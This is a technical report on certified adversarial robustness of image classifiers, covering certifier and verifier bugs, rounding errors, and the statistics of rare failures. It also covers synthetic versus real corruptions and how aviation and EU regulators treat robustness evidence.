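An operator can't tell whether a received image is the original or an altered copy. The main reply to the attacks above is that, for small changes, this doesn't matter. The argument takes three steps:

1. The system receives an image x and certifies its label at radius r.
2. Suppose that x is an altered copy of a clean image x₀, and that the change was no longer than r. Distance is the same in both directions, so x₀ lies in the ball of radius r around x.
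3. Every image in that ball has the same label as x. The model would therefore have given x₀ the same label, and the alteration achieved nothing.

Zargarbashi and colleagues define false approvals for their faster method in the same way, by comparing the received input's label with the clean input's label, though the system never receives the clean input.

This reply fully answers the objection that a certified input may not be clean, provided that the attacker stayed within the stated limit and the system certified the image it received. The label can still be wrong. If the model mislabels x₀, the certificate guarantees that it also mislabels x. The reply also doesn't help against the attack of Vo and colleagues, in which the original was 4 away from the received image and the certificate covered only 1.23.

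Cullen and colleagues also discuss the view that partial protection is better than none. Measured distances give this view some support. When Weng and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50, attacks succeeded at average l2 distances of 0.21 to 0.77. A certificate of radius 1 rules out attacks of that size, so the attacker has to make larger changes.

Whether this is worth the lost accuracy depends on how risky larger changes are for the attacker. A person inspecting the images, or another program comparing them with a reference copy, may notice larger changes. Without such a check, an attacker has no reason to stop at a length of 1. A change of length 4, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, shifts each value by only 2.6 brightness levels.

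### Harmless changes outside the ball

A person can still recognise a traffic sign in brighter light, from a slightly different angle or with a sticker in one corner, but all these changes are very large when measured in the usual norms. The table gives three examples for a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Change | l2 length | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by a tenth of the range | 38.8 | 0.1 |
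| A black-and-white edge running the full height of the image moves sideways by one pixel | 25.9 | 1 |
| A sticker covers 1% of the image and changes every value there by half the range | 19.4 | 0.5 |

Even with σ = 1 and 100,000 unanimous votes, smoothing can't certify an l2 radius above 3.8. An attacker who rotates the image or adds a sticker is therefore outside the threat model from the start. Cullen and colleagues make the same objection, that the norm in a certificate may not match the changes an attacker would choose. (Ordinary weather and camera movement cause similar changes without any attacker.)

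It would be better to certify the alteration itself, with its strength as the input that varies, than to increase the radius to 38.8. Uniform brightening moves the image along a single line, so a verifier would have to consider one number instead of 150,528. A ball of radius 38.8 also contains every other change of the same length, including many that destroy the picture.

One of the two benchmarks of this kind in the 2025 verification competition, described by Kaulen and colleagues, concerns shear, which slants a handwritten digit. Its designers trained a generator to produce slanted digits and connected it to a digit classifier. The verifier has to prove that the classifier is right for every image the generator can produce from a given digit within a stated range of settings. The proof does not cover a real slanted digit that the generator cannot reproduce.

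The other benchmark, MetaRoom, tests robustness to camera movement. It sets limits for each pixel at the lowest and highest values that occur as the camera moves within a given range. The verifier then lets every pixel vary independently between its limits. This covers every real view in the range, so a proof is valid for the camera. But it also covers many images that no camera could take, such as one in which neighbouring pixels correspond to different camera positions. These extra images make the property harder to prove, and misclassifying just one of them prevents a certificate. This may be one reason the benchmark uses such tiny movements.

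These methods meet the objection only for alterations that someone has described. An attacker can combine a rotation with a sticker or choose an alteration that is not on the list. An operator can't add up separate certificates to cover a combination, for the same reason that separate image and text certificates don't cover a joint attack.

### Harmful changes inside the ball

A certified ball can also be too large. If the true class changes somewhere inside it, a model that keeps its prediction throughout the ball must be wrong on some inputs in it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They changed images by amounts small enough that certified networks provably kept their predictions, yet human labellers assigned the changed images to a different class. They call this failure excessive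 invariance, meaning that the model does not change its prediction when it should. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make this failure worse.

In the l-infinity norm, a radius of 0.5 is too large for images with values from 0 to 1, because changing each value by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. If a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 both had certificates of radius 0.5, both certificates would cover the grey image, and the model would have to give it both labels. So a model can certify all its predictions at this radius only if it gives every image the same label.

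The l2 norm has a similar problem with small details. Suppose a model reports the colour of a distant traffic light that covers 2 by 2 pixels. Switching the light from pure red to pure green changes two values in each pixel by 1, the full range, which gives an l2 change of √8, or 2.83. A certificate of radius 3 for "red" would therefore also cover the image with the green light. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet photographs at that radius. A correct model could not certify both traffic light images beyond 1.41, half the distance between them, so a larger radius would be a sign of a worse model.

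No single l2 radius can cover a faint change of 8/255 in every value and also exclude a light of 8 by 8 pixels turning green, because the faint change has a length of 12.2 and the colour change only 11.3. The l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 does both, so it fits this task much better, though it may be the wrong choice for other tasks. The l2 ball of radius 3 and the one-edit text certificate also include small changes that should change the answer, such as replacing "bomb" with "cake" in the text case.

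A valid certificate can guarantee a mistake if its threat model includes changes that alter the true class. The model gives the same prediction before and after such a change, so at least one of the two predictions is wrong. A better proof or a more reliable verifier would certify the same mistake. Avoiding it requires a threat model in which the true class stays the same, and choosing one takes human judgment about the task.

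### Bugs in certification software

So far every certificate has been valid for its stated ball. A mathematical method can be sound while the program that implements it is not. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found three faults in a program by Leino and colleagues that certifies predictions by comparing margins with Lipschitz constants:

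- For networks with small weights in one layer, the program could calculate a Lipschitz constant that was far too low.
- It certified any input for which all class scores were equal. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero, but the program certified it at any radius.
- Rounding could turn the Lipschitz constant of a network with very tiny weights into zero. Any positive margin divided by zero gives an unlimited radius.

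To test the first fault, Tobler and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with no defence against attacks, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. The two changes cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constant stays practically the same. The program nevertheless reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified. Someone could publish a fragile network prepared this way, and a buyer who checked it with the program would conclude that it was robust.

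A deeper weakness was the use of power iteration to calculate the constants. A certificate needs an upper bound, but power iteration, like CLEVER, produces only an estimate. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's matrix and measures how much the matrix stretches it. The measured stretch can approach the maximum but never exceed it, so stopping early gives a constant that is too low and a radius that is too large. For example, if a matrix multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves another unchanged, a starting vector with no component in the first direction gives a result of 1 instead of 10.

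### Testing verifiers with hidden errors

Bugs in a verifier are hard to notice because even when nobody can find a counterexample to a reported proof, one may exist. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with planted errors. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen points by a very small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else in the ball. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the planted errors that the attacks missed. This left 26 small networks with 206 hidden errors. Any claimed proof of robustness for one of these cases must be false.

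Marabou's 2023 version claimed 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, each claimed ten when using their usual strategy of splitting neurons by sign. All of these were on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces groups of neighbouring values with their average. PyRAT claimed none but could not process the transformers. No tool claimed a false proof on the simpler networks, which had only standard layers and ReLUs.

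The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools calculate bounds with a software library that assumed pooling groups never overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Agreement between the two tools was therefore weak evidence that a proof was correct. The developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

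The benchmark also shows that a failed attack proves little. These networks have only 10 to 75 input values, yet the attacks missed 206 errors known to exist. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the planted points to the decision boundary on two of the networks. On both, the average was less than 0.001, within balls of radius 0.2 or 0.5, so an attack has little chance of finding a region that small.

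### Rounding errors

Computers store most network values with about seven significant digits and round after every step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. For example, adding 1 to 100 million in this format gives 100 million, and subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. If this number is the predicted class's lead, the class would appear tied when the addition is done first, even though it is clearly ahead when the subtraction is done first.

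Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but a network rounds its calculations when it runs. In the 2025 neural network verification competition, the organisers found counterexamples that changed the prediction on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the tools twice, first accepting only exact counterexamples and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results under revised rules. The table gives the number of incorrect results for the tools that took part in both years.

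| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation but supplied no valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs. SobolBox searches by sampling, and its developer calls its safety claims unsound. The highest count in 2026, 955, came from Agate, a new tool that its developer describes as a work in progress.

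Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem, so one tool can prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. The increase from 0 to 19 for NNV therefore doesn't show that 19 of its proofs were false. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof.

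Rounding errors of this kind matter only when the margin is extremely small, so a user can guard against most of them by requiring a proved margin well above zero. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding in its bounds, which a verifier can do by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Neither precaution would have protected against the fault in average pooling, or the far too low Lipschitz constants for networks with small weights in one layer, because those errors could be large.

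### Verifying the certifier

Tobler and colleagues addressed these faults by writing a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that mathematically checks code against its specification. Under their specification, the program may certify an output only if every input within the radius receives the same label. The certifier calculates an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes, using a sound method instead of power iteration, then compares each input's margins with these bounds. It uses exact fractions to avoid rounding in the certification step.

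Verifying the certifier's code meets the objection that the code may be wrong, but Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much work as writing it. Their certifier handles only networks made of fully connected layers and ReLUs, and they tested it on small images. They also acknowledge that some rounding issues remain. A proof about exact arithmetic does not automatically apply to a network that rounds in use. Even a perfectly verified certifier would certify a classifier that gives every input the same label, because its specification does not require the label to be correct.

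Proving the whole program correct would take far more work for large verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which use GPUs and change every year. Instead, the verifier could write out each proof in a form that a much smaller program can check. A bug in the verifier would then lead to a rejected proof instead of a false certificate, and users would have to trust only the small checker. Such tools exist, but Zhou and colleagues note that each works only with a particular verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, the competition deters incorrect results mainly through its scoring, which deducts as many points for one incorrect result as it awards for 15 correct ones.

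## Does a laboratory robustness figure predict failures in operation?

A laboratory robustness figure does not predict failures in operation on its own. A certified radius or an accuracy under attack describes how a model behaves on chosen test inputs under a chosen set of alterations. The failure rate in operation also depends on which inputs the model receives and how they are altered before they reach it. Some laboratory scores help rank models by how well they handle certain natural changes, such as snow, but these scores work badly for other changes, and even a perfect ranking does not give a failure rate.

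### From certified accuracy to a failure rate

Suppose a clean input x₀ reaches the system as x₀ + δ, where δ is any alteration, accidental or deliberate, that leaves the true class unchanged. If the model classifies x₀ correctly with a valid certificate at radius r, and δ is no longer than r, the output is correct. A wrong output therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail, which gives

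P(wrong output) ≤ P(x₀ is not correctly certified at r) + P(‖δ‖ > r).

The largest LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet, so the chance that x₀ is not correctly certified is 58.8%. Even if no alteration exceeded the radius, the inequality would bound the share of wrong outputs only at 58.8%, which is useless for a system that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion inputs.

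Better proofs would not help much here, because the network misclassifies 43.0% of the unaltered photographs. Only the other 15.8 points come from correct predictions that it could not certify. Training for certification also tends to increase errors on unaltered images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reduces this effect by training a certifiable network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one, but notes that the best certifiable networks are still far from ideal on unaltered images.

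An operator can get a tighter bound by refusing to act on any input that the system cannot certify on arrival. If δ is no longer than r, a received input with a certificate at r has the same label as its clean original. Therefore

P(wrong output with a certificate) ≤ P(the model misclassifies x₀) + P(‖δ‖ > r).

For LipNeXt, the misclassification term is still 43%. On an easier task with 99.9% accuracy, it would be 0.1%, but the system would have to refuse some inputs. The certificate would then cover small alterations, but someone would still have to measure the ordinary error rate.

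To estimate the chance of an alteration longer than r, an engineer needs records of the disturbances that the system meets in use, not just a standard test set. If sunlight brightens one frame in 100 by a tenth of the brightness range, which is far beyond any certified radius for ImageNet, the bound can't fall below 1%. A photograph taken in fog has no clean original, so δ has no definite length. The engineer would have to treat foggy scenes as clean inputs and include them in the test set as often as they occur in use.

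### How many trials a rare failure needs

Testing the whole system on inputs drawn from operation does not require knowing δ. If each input fails independently with probability p, n inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n when all n inputs pass, since −ln(0.05) is about 3.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
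|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs. Even a perfect score on all of them would have left a failure rate of 0.6% plausible.

A server that classifies 1,000 images a second would need only 35 days to process three billion, but a person checking one answer per second would need 95 years without a break. The trials must also be independent. Successive video frames of the same street are not, so three billion frames from 1,000 journeys are much weaker evidence than three billion separate scenes.

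Control systems need far more trials because they process so many inputs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement that the chance of failure during a 10-hour mission be at most one in a billion. At ten inputs per second, the mission has 360,000 inputs, so the probability of failure on each input can be at most about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a program just met this requirement, a tester would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

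Systems that receive inputs rarely are easier to test, if testing runs faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that with one input per day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. They add that checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than running the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a failure-free test. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

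t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. Demonstrating a median time to failure of a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate such reliability by statistical testing.

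Every repair also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures gives confidence that it has not. The same applies to retraining a neural network, which can change its answer to any input.

Strong prior knowledge could replace some of the testing, but a certificate supplies only part of what is needed. Mechanical engineers gain confidence in a part by designing it for more stress than it will meet. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works because the part responds continuously and the stress is identifiable, and that software usually has neither property. A Lipschitz bound gives a neural network the continuity, but it measures stress as distance in a norm, and fog on the road is not a slightly larger version of the perturbations in the proof. In Littlewood and Strigini's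 terms, a proof covers a formal description of the product and its environment, and the real environment may differ.

### Does robustness to small perturbations carry over to natural change?

A laboratory robustness figure is mathematically linked to failures caused by random sensor noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, explains that moving the nearest adversarial example further away provably makes a classifier more robust to random noise. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at l2 distance r from the input, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each input value crosses it with probability Φ(−r/σ). With σ = 0.25, this probability is about 1 in 32,000 at r = 1 and less than one in a trillion at r = 2.

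The calculation assumes a flat boundary, though. In CIFAR-10 tests by Sutton and colleagues, noise changed far more predictions than it would with a flat boundary. Fog, glare and a new camera position also affect neighbouring pixels together, so they do not behave like independent noise. The same review warns that the distances used to find adversarial examples do not match such natural changes.

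*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the largest early comparison, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including artificial noise, attacks and unmodified photographs from other collections. It found that robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

Accuracy on the standard test set was a much better predictor. Among models without special robustness training, it explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the test set, and 95% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Taori and colleagues therefore separate two quantities:

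- Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the changed data minus the accuracy expected from ordinary models with the same standard accuracy.
- Relative robustness is the gain or loss on the changed data compared with the same model before the robustness training.

The distinction between effective and relative robustness matters for adversarially trained models. On one set of videos, scored by the worst prediction among about 20 neighbouring frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 percentage points. But adversarial training lowered their accuracy so much that relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 models. Their accuracy fell less than expected across similar frames, but they still made more mistakes than the original models. On a second set of videos, the corresponding averages were 4.9 and −0.7 points.

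Only training on more varied data improved effective robustness on several kinds of natural change, and not always. A model trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images lost 0.23 points. These models are from 2020 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

*RobustBench* (2020), a standard comparison of defended models, found that robustness to norm-bounded attacks persisted on other image collections and correlated strongly with robustness on the original one. This finding concerns resistance to the same attacks on different photographs. A model can keep that resistance and still misclassify more of the new photographs when there is no attack.

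### Synthetic weather and real weather

A more recent paper, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), compares simulated disturbances with real ones directly. It tests models that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street scene. The models all learned from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The paper compares each model's score on Cityscapes images altered by 15 kinds of artificial corruption with its score on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar places at night or in fog, rain or snow. The table gives the correlation between the two scores across models.

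| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Models rank in a fairly similar order on synthetic and real snow, even though the two look different to a person. Synthetic fog is a poor guide to performance in real fog, and synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of ice, is a better one. An evaluator could not have guessed this from the names of the corruptions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, but apparently from the same comparison, so it adds little independent support.

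Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons and that researchers need not collect real images of changed conditions. The overall correlation supports the first conclusion but not the second, because an engineer who needs a failure rate in fog has to test in real fog. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog, the correlation would be perfect, but the synthetic scores would still be 20 points too high.

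None of these artificial corruptions is a norm-bounded perturbation, so the study does not show that a larger certified radius helps in snow. The study also compares similar types of place. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites, and that no method could predict it at one site from tests at another. The studies above give no reason to expect that a norm-bounded certificate would make such a prediction possible for a new hospital or city.

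*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) describes adversarial patches, visible patterns that can cause misclassification when someone places them on an object. Like the sticker in the earlier example, a patch can lie far outside any certified ball. Neither the weather comparison nor the video tests included one.

### Do robustness metrics predict real attacks?

Meyers's doctoral thesis states that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance. This summarises the first of its six papers, which surveys five years of attacks and defences and adds new experiments. The experiments tested a range of defences against eight attacks on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. No defence helped against every attack, and all the defences reduced accuracy on undisturbed images.

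These experiments are good evidence that resistance to one laboratory attack does not predict resistance to another. They are weaker evidence about the real world, because they used standard image sets and tested no system in operation. Determining whether a metric predicts attacks on deployed systems would require data on incidents in use, which the experiments did not collect.

Meyers also treats the failure rate under attack as an upper bound on the failure rate in operation, and concludes that no known model is safe by international standards. The bound would hold if every natural disturbance lay within the attack's limits and the attack always found the worst case. But fog and stickers fall outside those limits, and it is doubtful that the attacks always found the worst case, because they were not provably the strongest possible.

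The experiments also divide the number of errors by computing time, so the error rate depends on the hardware. A classifier that gets one image in 100 wrong makes one error per second if it processes 100 images per second, and ten if it processes 1,000. A car's camera delivers frames at a fixed rate whatever the processor, so errors per second of computing time would have to be converted to errors per frame, and then to errors per hour of driving. The conclusion that these classifiers are far from safety-critical standards still holds, because their error rates are too high under any reasonable conversion.

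### The share of a ball that fails

A single misclassified point anywhere in the ball rules out a certificate. Probabilistic robustness instead measures the share of the ball that the model misclassifies under a stated distribution of perturbations. An evaluator can estimate this share for a model of any size by sampling. If 3,000 points are drawn at random from that distribution and the model labels them all correctly, the share is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, whatever the input dimension.

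The number of samples does not grow with the dimension, but the meaning of the result changes. Take a flat decision boundary halfway between an input and the edge of the ball, and draw points uniformly from the ball. The share beyond the boundary is:

| Input dimension | Share of the ball that fails |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | below 10⁻¹⁹² |
| 150,528 (224 by 224 colour image) | below 10⁻⁹⁴⁰³ |

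As in the earlier noise tests, random perturbations of an image would almost never reveal an error that an attacker could easily reach. The tiny share of perturbations that cause errors is still an accurate figure, and it is reassuring if the accidental disturbance really is uniform noise.

Real disturbances rarely spread evenly over all directions. Suppose a film of dirt on the lens changes the image in only two independent directions, and one of them leads straight to the boundary. If the changes are uniformly distributed within a disc, the failing share is again 20% for the same model, image and radius. In high dimensions the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution of disturbances, and assuming uniform noise across all directions usually makes the model look most robust.

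### Weighting by the operational profile

A failure rate also depends on how often each kind of input occurs. The operational profile is the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into small cells and estimate how often inputs fall in each cell during operation and what share of the cell the model misclassifies. They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add the products to get the probability of misclassification per input.

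A detector with two inputs, brightness and distance, shows how much the profile matters. Splitting each input's range in half gives four cells. The failure rates below and the profiles of the two fleets using this detector are invented.

| Cell | Share that fails | Day fleet's inputs | Night fleet's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, near | 0.01% | 60% | 10% |
| Bright, far | 0.1% | 30% | 10% |
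| Dark, near | 1% | 9% | 40% |
| Dark, far | 10% | 1% | 40% |
| Failure rate | | 0.23% | 4.4% |

The detector fails about 20 times as often in the night fleet as in the day fleet, although its robustness in each cell is the same. A test set with equal numbers from each cell would give a failure rate of 2.8%, which is wrong for both fleets. Rare conditions also need careful counting, because dark, distant scenes make up 1% of the day fleet's inputs but cause 44% of its failures.

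If n samples from a cell produce no failures, the model could still plausibly fail on a share of up to 3/n of the cell. A certificate proving that the model is right throughout the cell reduces that share to zero. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition have five inputs, so dividing each input into ten parts gives 100,000 cells, which a fast verifier could work through.

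For images, the method doesn't have enough data. The number of cells becomes astronomical, as it does for verifiers that split input ranges, and 50,000 test photographs can occupy at most 50,000 of them. Certified balls around the test images don't solve this. If two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.3 in each value, they are about 116 apart, so balls of radius 1 would contain almost no later photographs. Certificates on a test set therefore only help to estimate how often certification succeeds.

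One solution is to define cells by the directions in which realistic images vary. With about 20 such directions, splitting each in half gives roughly a million cells. But another trained model usually has to find these directions, and its errors affect the estimate. The estimate also excludes perturbations that move an image off the surface of realistic images. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that scale and the lack of correctly labelled data are serious difficulties, and describe their solutions as preliminary.

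### Accidents and attackers

An operational profile is an average, so it suits accidents, which happen independently of the model's weaknesses, whereas an attacker looks for those weaknesses. In the example, an attacker who can choose only the conditions would pick dark, distant scenes and raise the day fleet's failure rate from 0.23% to 10%. One who can also choose the exact input would pick one that makes the model fail, raising the rate to 100%.

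Reducing the average failure rate does not remove this problem. Even after three billion random trials without an error, one input in a billion could plausibly still fail, and an attacker who finds such an input can use it repeatedly. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that every input has the same independent chance of failure, which is no longer true once someone repeats a known failure. The marginal guarantee of proxy certificates has the same weakness if the attacker can choose which clean inputs arrive.

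A pointwise certificate is the better tool against small deliberate changes. But the probability that an attacker's change exceeds the certified radius, P(‖δ‖ > r), depends on the attacker's access and motives. Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often dirt will cover a lens, but they cannot estimate from past records how often someone will attack next year, especially after a working method becomes public.

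## What evidence of robustness do aviation, medicine, driving and energy accept?

Regulators in these sectors want evidence that a system tolerates disturbance, but they mostly let the developer set how much disturbance it must tolerate and how far its output may move. A certificate can supply part of that evidence. It is most useful when a model has few inputs, each with a physical unit, because engineers can then take the limits from sensor tolerances and maintenance margins. Developers of systems that process camera images usually have to rely on tests.

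### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has detailed proposals, but the main ones are still drafts. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, described its position in a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026. It had proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper, in June 2026. Comments on the guidance were due by 12 August, according to EASA's announcement (2026). A second rule proposal was planned for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), but EASA's September paper lists only the first.

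That paper lists robustness testing alongside requirements, data quality, performance monitoring and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, give more detail in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They explain that under EASA's guidance, applicants choose suitable performance metrics, test the model on independent data that reflect its use, and give a measurable bound on how well it generalises to new inputs. Robustness includes resistance to small perturbations as well as behaviour in adverse conditions. Applicants may support their case with robustness guarantees, but usually alongside extensive testing.

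The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the FAA expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. One is sensitivity, defined as the change in output with respect to an input perturbation. This definition doesn't specify a norm or perturbation size, or distinguish average from worst-case change. A susceptibility ratio and a proven Lipschitz bound would both fit it, though only the bound covers the worst case.

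The FAA has agreed on the evidence for one neural network, which suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions and its training data, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The network is at design assurance level D because the pilot makes the decision. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D for minor effects and E for none.

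A joint standard, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, could bring the European and American approaches together. The draft described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) applies only up to level C, and only to models that learn from labelled data before deployment and don't change in use. A neural network therefore couldn't qualify for a level A function under this draft, however good its robustness figures were. The two standards bodies aimed to publish in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

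EASA's guidance requires applicants to show complete coverage of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). High-dimensional inputs make this especially difficult. If a landing camera's domain has four parameters, such as distance and visibility, and each has ten ranges, there are 10,000 combinations to test. Each combination includes an enormous number of different images, so testing every combination doesn't cover every possible input. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, says that several areas still need research to find practicable ways to meet the agency's objectives.

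### A maintenance network with physical limits

Collins Aerospace's remaining-life networks show how a proof can answer an engineering question. They estimate how long a mechanical component, such as a bearing, will last, so that an airline can replace it when necessary and not on a fixed schedule. The 400 to 800 inputs are sensor readings from a series of moments. For example, 20 measurements at each of 20 moments would give 400 inputs. Collins proposed three kinds of property for the verification competition, as Ladner and colleagues describe:

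- Robustness: if 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, the predicted life stays within a set limit.
- Monotonicity: if certain inputs shift by 5% to 20% in one direction, the prediction moves only in the expected direction.
- If-then: if the inputs lie in given ranges, the prediction lies in an expected range.

Ordinary image certificates have no counterpart to monotonicity. If a bearing vibrates more as it wears, stronger vibration should not increase its predicted life. For a recorded input x with predicted life f(x), the verifier has to show that f(x′) ≤ f(x) for every x′ with stronger vibration in the stated range. Since f(x) is a known number, the verifier only needs an upper bound on the network's output, which bound propagation can provide.

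The limits in these properties can have a physical meaning. An engineer can take the 5% from a sensor's data sheet and the permitted change in predicted life from the maintenance schedule, whereas a change of eight brightness levels in every pixel doesn't correspond to a particular camera fault. The output limit can also be set relative to the true value. For a simulated aircraft engine, *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) accepted predictions within 10 of the actual remaining life. Proving this property shows that the prediction is accurate as well as stable, but only for data in which the true remaining life is known.

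The robustness properties don't cover some common faults. A window contains 20 moments, so a miscalibrated sensor would alter 20 inputs at once, more than the 16 that the properties allow to change. The robustness and monotonicity properties also hold only around recorded inputs, and a small ball around a typical recording doesn't reach the edge of the operating domain. Collins Aerospace (2023) describes robustness more broadly, as the response to inputs near that edge, and compares this with testing conventional aviation software on abnormal inputs.

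EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* examined how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning, using remaining-life estimation as the example. It addressed EASA's objectives on the stability of the training process and the trained model. Because the project was a research partnership, it is evidence that EASA will consider formal proofs, but not that it has approved a system because of one.

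Collins has also developed a method, presented in a recorded MathWorks talk, for proving a network's accuracy across its whole input space. The method splits the space into regions and uses a verifier to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. If the proof fails for a region, the method can split that region further. Collins intends the method for networks with few inputs and clear bounds on each, so it is unlikely to suit the remaining-life networks, which have hundreds of inputs.

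### The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions adversarial examples as a threat and backup systems as a way to achieve robustness, but it doesn't set a radius or an error rate. The Act leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that both the definition of robustness and the methods for assessing it are underspecified, which leaves providers unsure how to show compliance.

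These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July. The law postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aviation follows its own route, through a November 2025 proposal that EASA wrote to turn the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation specifications.

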